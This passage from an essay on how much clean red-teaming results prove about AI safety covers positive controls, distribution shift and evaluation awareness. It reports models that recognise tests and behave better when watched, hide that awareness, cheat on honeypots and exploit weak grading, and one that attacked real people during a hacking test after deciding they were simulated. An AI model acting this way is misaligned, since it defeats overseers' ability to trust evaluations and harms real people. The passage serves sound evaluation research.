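Testers can't work out *q*₁ from a clean result, because either a weak team or a safe model can produce one. They have to run the same kind of campaign on a reference model they know is unsafe and see how often the campaign succeeds. Scientists call this a positive control. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against them.

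Tests with known answers serve the same purpose. Suppose an attack finds only 11% of known failures, as the better attack tried on GPT-2 did. Even if the attack never succeeded against a safe model, one failed attempt would provide only 0.17 bits of evidence for safety and lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 47%.

A reliable estimate of *q*₁ takes many campaigns. If a team breaks the reference model in nine attempts out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for *q*₁ runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If *q*₁ is at the lower end and *q*₀ is 0.1, a clean campaign provides about one bit of evidence instead of 3.17.

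Measuring *q*₀ is even harder, because testers need a model that they already know is acceptable. When nobody can measure *q*₀, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for it, which understates the evidence and so errs on the safe side. The reference model also may not resemble the one under test. Developers often make a reference model by removing refusals, which may leave it much easier to break than a model with one well-hidden weakness.

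### Clean results under the wrong conditions

More trials don't help if they come from the wrong distribution. If none of a billion runs of the two-step program with a working sensor takes more than 90 cycles, we can correctly use the rule of three to put the share of runs above 90 cycles below 3 in a billion, but only for runs on that bench.

Kaur gives a short proof of the general point. Suppose all the harmful answers come from a group of queries that is extremely rare in the test but makes up almost all real use. The test will be clean, and nearly every real query will cause harm. A clean result therefore doesn't limit the failure rate in use unless testers add an assumption that links the distribution of test queries to the distribution of real ones.

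One such assumption is that no query is more than *c* times as common in use as in the test. It follows that

failure rate in use ≤ *c* × failure rate in the test

With 520 clean prompts and *c* = 10, the failure rate in use is below 5.7%. For ordinary users, *c* might be small enough for the bound to be useful. But an attacker can send the same query every time, so if that query makes up one in a billion of the test distribution, *c* is a billion and the bound is meaningless.

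Kaur also compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks and the messages were mostly ordinary, so this difference doesn't mean the benchmarks are flawed. As Kaur acknowledges, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and no large public collection of real attacks exists to check them against.

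Withstanding red-teaming doesn't show that a model is safe with ordinary users, even if red-teaming is harsher than ordinary use. Engineers can test a bridge under more than its normal load because a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning doesn't carry over to software, because a program fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. A model that resists every expert jailbreak may still give a dangerous answer to an innocent but unusual question about medicines.

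Timing engineers have a similar problem when they test each program alone. Graydon and Bate point out that engineers often estimate the WCET as if a task ran alone on the processor without interruption. They then have to show that they have allowed for everything else that happens in the finished system.

### When the test changes the behaviour

Measuring a program can make a test unrepresentative. In the benchmark of Betts and colleagues, the recording code made the WCET estimate too high. That error was on the safe side, but others may not be. If developers remove the recording code before delivery, the rest of the program moves in memory, and some parts may run slower than they did in the test. Graydon and Bate therefore expect developers to show that their measurements reflect the system as delivered. Developers can do this by leaving the recording code in the product or by using external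 tracing hardware.

The problem is harder for language models because a model may recognise a test and act differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, or test awareness, and it is common in recent models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

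Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, 43%, is a narrower measure. The company's investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). OpenAI also found more signs of test awareness in its newest large model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

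Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. A tester who reads only what the models write could conclude that awareness had fallen when it had risen.

### What test awareness does to behaviour

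These percentages don't show whether a model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test. cheema mainly complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A model that openly mentions its suspicion and one that hides a bad intention could both count towards the 43%.

The most obvious fear is that models behave well only while someone is watching, and some evidence supports it. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark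 of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a substantial one. True and false descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

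The two findings can be reconciled. The line peralice added described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, so Fable 5.2 had a strong hint about the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks a test measures good conduct, or push past a warning it would respect in real use if it thinks the test measures persistence.

A model can also do harm because it believes its environment is simulated. In an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have about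 a 31% chance of a clean result.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so believing that the targets were simulated can't be the whole explanation for its attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

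Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may be better trained, or they may be more aware of being tested. Both explanations predict the same clean results, so more tests of the same kind can't show which is correct.

Kaur's formula shows how much a clean result can lose in this way. Suppose a campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, but the unsafe model recognises nine campaigns in ten and then behaves like the acceptable one. The chance of breaking it falls to

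0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

A clean campaign now gives 0.13 bits instead of 3.17, so the testers need about 24 campaigns to learn what they thought they had learned from one. If the model recognises every campaign, no number of campaigns is enough. Measuring *q*₁ on a reference model won't reveal the problem unless that model is equally good at recognising tests. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness of being tested, so the problem may become harder to detect as it gets worse.

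### Whether more realistic tests solve the problem

Many researchers reply that testers should build tests that models can't tell apart from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "deployment simulation" as one of the company's methods. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a simulation based on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, to forecast how the model would misbehave. This addresses the mismatch between test prompts and real ones, at least for the kinds of work already in the traffic, but it can't represent an attack that nobody has yet tried.

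Some evidence suggests that natural tasks reveal more than honeypots do. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of peralice's honeypots, and its average cheating rate over the whole benchmark was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, and has mainly become better at avoiding recognisable traps. One task can't establish this, but these results are what one would expect if the honeypots had become too easy to spot.

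In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 targeted real people but reasoned that they were simulated. Testers therefore can't assume that a realistic simulation will convince a model that the stakes are real. Opus 4.6 rarely disclosed its awareness that it was being tested, so a model not mentioning a test doesn't show that the simulation worked.

A better check is to measure the gap between tests and real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has started to track this gap. If it stayed small across many models and tasks, that would support the linking assumption that a clean result depends on. The method works best for common decisions, such as whether an agent respects a warning. For a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, a developer would need millions of real conversations to measure the gap, and some users would experience the failure before the developer had finished.

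Researchers with access to a model's internals can also suppress the model's awareness of being tested and repeat the test, roughly as Hobbhahn describes. If the result stays clean, that awareness is less likely to explain it. If failures appear, the original result was probably too favourable, although the intervention might have caused them by damaging something else in the model.

Until such checks are routine, testers have good reason to treat good and bad results differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it suspected a simulation. A model that attacks people because it has wrongly decided they are simulated may make the same mistake in real use. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because an unsafe model would also have a reason to behave well.
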